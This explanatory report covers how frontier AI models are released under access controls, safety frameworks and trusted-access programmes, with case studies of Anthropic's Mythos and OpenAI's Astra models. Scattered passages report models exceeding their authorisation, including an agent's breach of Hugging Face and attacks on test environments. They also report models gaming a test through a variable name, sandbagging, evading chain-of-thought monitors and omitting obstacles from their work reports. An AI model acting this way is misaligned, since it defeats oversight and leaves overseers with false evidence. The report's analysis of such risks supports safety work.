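# Securing frontier AI model deployment: access controls, release safeguards and voluntary testing

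## What are the protections around a frontier model release meant to prevent?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the few companies that build them. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that two years ago the public knew AI best for simple tasks such as finding information and generating images. Frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

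Deployment means putting a model to use. It is called internal deployment when the users are the developer's own staff and release when they are outsiders. Developers and governments protect both kinds of deployment with rules on who may use a model, filters on what it will do for its users, security for the computers that hold it, and tests before and after release. A protection that works well against one danger often has no effect on another.

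### Hosted access and downloadable weights

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. Most people use a model through an app, which sends what they type to the developer's servers and returns an answer. A business can also connect its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). In both cases, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. In April 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers as a "gated research preview" (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Those customers could send work to the model but could not copy it.

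The third route is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The developer can later take the file off its own site, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or run it without the developer's filters.

A developer that provides hosted access to a model can close an account, tighten a filter overnight or shut the model off for everyone. These measures can only limit future use. If a customer has already used the model to write an attack program, they still have the program after the developer closes their account.

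### Four dangers

The most familiar danger is misuse by customers, in which someone asks the model for help with a crime and gets it. Developers respond by training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and running classifiers, which are separate models that score inputs or outputs and block or flag the dangerous ones. In its system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic said its worry in biology and chemistry is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached that point, but still put strong real-time classifiers on it.

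Filters are less useful in cybersecurity because a defender looking for a flaw to repair may send the same request as an attacker looking for one to exploit. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the defender. This is the main reason for access controls, which sort users by who they are rather than by what they ask.

Stealing the model's weights bypasses all of these measures. A thief can run the model without the classifiers or an account that the developer could close, so for the thief it is in effect an open-weight model. Preventing theft requires ordinary security raised to a high level: limits on which employees can access the weights, defences on the servers, and checks on data leaving the developer's network.

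A model that can run programs and use the internet may do damage during a task that its user thought harmless. Anthropic reported rare instances in which its models took actions they had clearly been told not to take, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to deliberately hide having done so. Classifiers that look for criminal requests help little when the request is innocent, so developers rely on alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, limits on what the model can access, and monitoring of what it does with that access.

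Harm can also come from use inside the developer before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released. Rules about customer access could not have prevented the breach because no customers were involved. A safety review before staff start using a model can help at this stage, as can a test environment that the model cannot get out of. Legislators can easily overlook this risk. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns that covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured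 testing, so it seems to exclude the OpenAI breach.

Internal use also carries a slower risk. A developer can use a model for AI research and so speed up the arrival of stronger models that nobody yet knows how to control. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this risk, which a model reaches when it compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

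### The life of one model

Mythos Preview is a useful example of how a release proceeds because Anthropic published an unusually full account of it. During training, the company saved snapshots of the model. It also had a "helpful-only" version, which it used in some risk evaluations to see what the model could do without safeguards. Training is the developer's decision alone, and almost everything about it is still reversible because the company can stop, retrain or delete the model. But the weights already exist, so they could be stolen before the model is released.

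Internal use came next. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic also made this decision itself. It could cut off staff access at any moment, but it could not have undone any damage the model had already caused to Anthropic's systems or anyone else's.

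Internal tests begin before training ends. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots of a model, using automated tests, trials that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and experts who try to provoke bad behaviour. Its specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about risk. A bad result at this stage can still stop the release. Tests of Mythos Preview showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

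Anthropic then gave the unreleased model to several external groups, including government organisations, which tested it for cyber capability, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. The company used their results in its risk assessment but kept the release decision. Because the public did not yet have the model, Anthropic could still withhold it without a recall.

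On 7 April Anthropic released a model to a limited group of organisations, for defensive security work only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic stated explicitly that its safety policy, which ties protections to capability thresholds, had not required it to withhold the model. The year's most discussed restriction was therefore voluntary, and another developer with the same policy could have released the model widely without breaking any rule. A company can revoke this kind of access partner by partner, but it may not always know who has it. GZERO Media noted reports that some unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

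Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, which would have let anyone with an account use it. It planned to try out new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, and in October it offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, an example of what developers call trusted access. A developer can reverse the general release of a hosted model, but doing so achieves less with each day that passes, because more of the model's answers are already in circulation. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can no longer withdraw it or control its use.

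The developer monitors a model for jailbreaks for as long as the model is in use. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and the developer may pay outsiders to find them. When someone finds one, the developer can adjust a classifier or suspend an account the same day.

The last step is withdrawing the model, and a government may make that decision instead of the company. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order is effective because the model runs on servers that can be switched off, and nobody could have carried it out if the weights had been public.

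### Mythos Preview and the US debate

Before April 2026 the administration had treated most safety testing as a burden left over from President Biden. Mythos Preview made that position hard to keep. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software in a few weeks, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House, and the Treasury and other agencies were interested in getting the model, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). By early May officials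 were discussing government review of new models before release. Goldman (2026) observed in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the argument had moved away from ethics and existential danger towards cyberwarfare and infrastructure.

How much else changed is open to dispute. The Week's *AI* listed Mythos first among three causes of the shift. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* went further and argued that worries about the model did very little to alter the administration's overall approach, since the order that followed in June asked developers to cooperate and required nothing of them. The shift in focus to cybersecurity is easier to show than a change in policy, because Executive Order 14409 defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities alone. A model whose only serious danger was biological would fall outside it.

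### Tests, frameworks, standards, audits and licences

Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 such tests by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A test does not by itself determine whether a model is released, which depends on the arrangement under which the test is done.

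A voluntary framework sets out steps that a developer can decline without penalty. For example, under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that coverage has gaps if a major developer does not take part.

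A binding standard is a legal requirement, and it can apply to a company's conduct or to the model itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to conduct. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets.

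In an audit, an outside body checks whether a developer did what its own policies or the law require. Illinois will require these audits every year from 2028. Six technology companies voluntarily accepted outside audits in a September accord with President Trump, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An auditor who checks a company against its own policy can only be as strict as that policy, so a company can pass the audit even if its model is dangerous.

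Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

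If the government is slow to respond, a developer that needs a licence must wait, while one that only has to submit to a compulsory test may still be able to release its model. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency, and would generally make deployment depend on following the agency's recommendations, but it would let them deploy if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even a voluntary review can come close to a licence if developers do not feel free to refuse it or to release before it ends. The June order expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing, yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the unpublished framework that came out of it a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues likewise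 saw Schiff's bill as formalising what the administration already does.

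## How does a developer decide whether a model may be released?

No US law requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model, so the company decides for itself. The largest developers do this under policies they write and publish, called frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names the dangers it is watching for, sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and promises stronger protections for any model that reaches one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reports that three developers with early frameworks all planned tests to draw out a model's full capabilities and set conditions for halting development or deployment if their protections proved too weak.

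### From a named danger to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good guide to the process. OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research. OpenAI also studies several other dangers, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in tests), but sets no thresholds for them.

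Each of the three areas has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new route.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
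| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

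The developer then tests the model, often measuring the danger indirectly. No company can ask a model to build a dangerous virus and see whether it works, so OpenAI uses substitute tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, describes one based on a human protein. Testers gave the model laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations and asked it to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The company admitted that choosing this level was difficult. It also retired an older biology test, partly because some versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

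The result determines which protections the model needs. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and tighter security during development, although for self-improvement the framework requires only the tighter security. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

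At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, then recommends what to do. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the 2025 texts, describes similar arrangements at other companies, also within their own governance. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, while Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

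Finally, the developer publishes an account of its findings, usually in a system card. California law now requires large developers to publish their frameworks as well. In May OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

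### When the tests leave doubt

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it was sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume that the model can do more than it showed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company sets a lower alert threshold in its tests to get a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. A model that triggers the alert may not be dangerous yet, but the company must prepare a response plan, which bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve.

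Where Anthropic had doubts about Mythos Preview, it added safeguards in biology and chemistry but relied on its best estimate in AI research. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found that the model had reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next. Similarly, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to Astra, which scored below the warning levels for Critical.

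A developer's conclusion that its model has not reached the next threshold deserves more scrutiny than the opposite conclusion, because it lets the developer avoid stronger protections. In biology, this conclusion depends heavily on indirect tests and on warning levels that the developer chose itself.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. Its staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Astra was still in development and had played no part in the Hugging Face breach in July.

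OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August it said this work was still paused, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own, including during training, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test it.

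It is hard to say whether this amounted to the halt that the framework demands. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, for longer. On 28 August it restarted the paused large run, and on 1 September it formally designated Astra as Critical. In the same announcement it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The instruction to halt applies to Critical models, and by the time OpenAI called Astra Critical, it considered the necessary protections to be in place. OpenAI slowed down while it was unsure, but the company itself decided by how much.

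The designation rested on several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On this test, Astra did much better than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

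Trials on real software were more convincing. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. Experts watched for safety but were not allowed to help. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts realised that this version lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

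Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, but the detailed accounts of OpenAI's own trials cover only one browser and one operating system. These results could have supported a High rating instead, so the Critical rating was cautious.

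The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first announced its doubts. A limited group of organisations got the model first and most paying customers followed, but users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The widely available version could review code for security problems, but OpenAI said it would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. At first, only a small group of vetted testers could use the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered high risk, and ran monitors that could stop a task if the model seemed to exceed its instructions. It warned customers that these checks would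 sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The monitors were also the weakest part of the case for release. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, said that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to hide its actions, it could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

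OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it planned to publish these reports with each new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. For Astra, it published a summary and withheld details it thought unsuitable for the public, such as information that could help attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot check the whole argument as a result.

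### Safety cases

A developer can also decide by writing out the argument that a model is safe and checking whether it holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

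A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For Astra, the main claim would be that releasing the model under OpenAI's conditions does not create an unacceptable risk of severe cyber harm. To support it, OpenAI would have to show that attackers cannot get the model to build serious attacks. It could point out that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, even without the additional filters that protect the released version. It could add that four private companies it asked to try to break the safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

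OpenAI would also have to show that Astra will not attack anyone on its own initiative, or that monitors will catch it in time if it does. Astra's behaviour was encouraging in a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, which gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took that opportunity in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, a few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. The evidence for the monitors is worse, because Astra can sometimes evade them, so the case depends heavily on the model's good behaviour.

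When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a threshold rule usually lets work continue until a test finds a danger, so weak tests make it easier to proceed. Requiring a safety case reverses this effect, because weak tests give the developer less evidence to support its argument. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs continue, while the company can still avoid creating a more dangerous model.

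Anthropic's 2025 policy already included a version of this idea. It called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. But someone still has to judge whether the case is good enough. If the developer both writes and judges the case, the method makes the reasoning clearer but the judgment no more independent.

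### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, the first successor to Astra. In late September it said it was holding the model back after internal tests found it was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

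OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, and the framework's capability thresholds cover only what a model is able to do. The framework provides for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High or Critical, but it sets no threshold for how often a model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI therefore decided to withhold the model largely on its own judgement.

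GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement as well. No model OpenAI had previously released to customers had reached High in self-improvement. The release was still broad and commercial, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised API prices 20% lower than those of GPT-6 Astra.

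Some of the changes since September were internal. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. The system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in a critical review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives the terms of the release. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing. It also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group it had approved separately. After finding that the new models were easier to jailbreak in some respects, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

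The model's behaviour shows less sign of improvement. On most alignment tests both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles in reports on their work. Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. Even so, OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra seems to rest more on tighter controls than on better behaviour.

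A model rated High for self-improvement could undermine the framework itself. OpenAI warned that a model doing AI research could alter the code or results of safety tests, or mislead researchers about an experiment. If nobody noticed, the company might later release a more dangerous model based on false evidence.

### Can a developer judge its own model?

The main objection to these frameworks is that the same company writes the rule, applies it and can change it. A company is especially tempted to rewrite a rule that is about to hurt its business, and some evidence supports this concern. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the same month a model first approached the framework's Critical cyber threshold. Anthropic has dropped an earlier pledge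 to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise.

The people who apply the rule can also change. In late July, days before the first warning about Astra, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks. The Astra decision shows that the assessments could still produce unwelcome results, but the company no longer had a separate unit whose main job was to look for the worst cases.

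Developers can reply that nobody else is in a position to make the decision. They can test a model while it is still in training, read its chain of thought, examine its internal workings and remove its refusals. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of its first worrying results, which few outside bodies could have done. Developers also do not appear to always decide in their own favour. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though some of the evidence was mixed, and it gave up a planned release when no threshold required it to.

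This reply explains why the developer should run tests, but not why it should also have the final say. A company can give outsiders much of its own access. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, a version of Astra with its biology refusals removed. Outsiders can also find things that the developer's own tests miss. For GPT-6.2 Astra, scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High biology threshold and rose slightly overall on its tests for the Critical threshold. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. One writer, Thezvi, suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Other outside biology results were mixed, but a company relying only on its own tests would not have known about the disagreement.

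Expertise is also a weaker argument for letting the developer choose how much risk is acceptable. A severe cyberattack would mostly harm people outside the company, who may not use its products, while the company earns the revenue from the release. For both Astra models, outside evaluators could report their findings, but OpenAI's leadership decided whether the remaining risk was low enough.

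## Who gets access to the most capable models, and on what terms?

A developer releasing a model has to choose who gets access and what they can do with it. It can stage the release, giving the model to successively larger groups and checking for problems between stages. It can also offer trusted access, which gives users it has vetted stronger capabilities or lighter safeguards than ordinary customers get.

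### From no release to open weights

| Who can use the model | What the developer checks | What it can log | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff only | Which employees need access | All use | All access |
| Named partners | The organisation, its purpose and its security | Use under each partner's agreement | Each partner's access |
| Vetted applicants | Identity, employer, purpose and account security | Requests and answers, usually for a fixed period | A user's access or a single capability |
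| Paying customers | A payment method and often the country | Requests and answers, unless the contract rules this out | Accounts and functions |
| Anyone with an account | Little more than an email address or phone number | The same, but with less idea of who the user is | Accounts, though the user may open another |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing, or acceptance of a licence | Downloads from its own site | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

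Developers have started at different points on this scale. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra outside the company, while Anthropic first gave named partners access to Mythos Preview. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September 2026, according to Business Today. As access widens, the developer knows less about each user and must rely more on filtering requests. Access to any hosted model can also depend on a user's location, because a developer may refuse customers in some countries or a government may order it to.

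### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered the roughly 50 original members of Project Glasswing, and later participants, up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. After that, it planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produced.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on, and the group also includes organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting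 access.

By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the slowest part was now verifying the flaws, reporting them and getting them fixed. It gave examples of flaws that had been fixed, including a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had tested the affected line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

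### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and with version 5.2 in November.

If a customer asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit or carry out a penetration test (an authorised mock attack), a classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Classifiers also block most biology research requests, which Opus 5 answers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

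Outside these areas, customers lose very little by using Fable instead of Mythos. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers has in effect reached Mythos, so vetting Mythos users works only as well as those classifiers do.

Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without going through the vetting, by running it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This presumably gives them much less freedom than direct access.

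### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Security professionals can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for access to Mythos and for fewer blocks on the company's other recent models. The programme has had three tiers since October.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Applicants describe their work and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

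Red Team Access allows penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must show that they do this work professionally. A testing firm might cite a recent public credit for finding a flaw, and a company's own team might submit staff certifications and confirm that each system's owners authorise tests in advance. Anthropic also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. It aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

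Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic limits it to 25 users per organisation and reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing partners moved to this tier.

Approval initially covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, and it cannot yet build a product that lets its customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps usage records to look for misuse, holding those for Mythos for 30 days, although some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

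### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI first relaxed the restrictions on its ordinary models for vetted users through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. In an example OpenAI gave, ordinary users who asked GPT-5.5 to exploit a known flaw got a warning or a refusal, while vetted users got a working demonstration. The company then trained models specifically for cybersecurity. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use the updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber at first.

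OpenAI's main programme for defenders is now Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws.

The difference between Blue and Red is large for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of test requests for such work for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, because the model itself still refused after OpenAI had removed the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95%. Blue makes almost no difference for these requests, though it may help with everyday defence.

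To join either tier, users must verify their identity, sign legal attestations and accept limits on what they use the models for. OpenAI monitors their activity. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

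OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it released on 5 November and rated Critical. It gave only selected Red customers access at first and promised the model to the rest over the following weeks. By default, customers' software can reach the model only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

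### How much of a head start do defenders get?

The argument for giving defenders a model first is that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. That advantage largely ends once someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, because attackers can remove its safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers, estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic gave a longer estimate in June, when it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

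Suppose a developer gives a finished model to the government on day 0, to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 90. The government's 30 days before partner access are the maximum that Executive Order 14409 provides for, and the partners' 60 days before public release are close to what the first Glasswing partners had. If the open-weight lag also starts on day 0 and every month has 30 days, the result is as follows.

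| | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight equivalent appears | Day 120 | Day 210 |
| Head start for partners | 90 days | 180 days |
| Head start for all other defenders | 30 days | 120 days |

If the developer had released the model to everyone on day 0, all defenders would have had 120 to 210 days before the open-weight equivalent appeared. A staged release therefore gives every defender less time with the model, and those outside the partner group lose the most. In return, the partners get 60 days in which ordinary customers, some of whom may be criminals, do not have the model. This trade is sensible if the developer doubts that its public safeguards would stop those criminals.

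The calculation assumes that rival developers progress at the same speed whether or not the model is public, but they may learn by studying a released model or training on its answers. If they can catch up only this way, the lag starts on day 90, and partners get 180 days even with a four-month lag.

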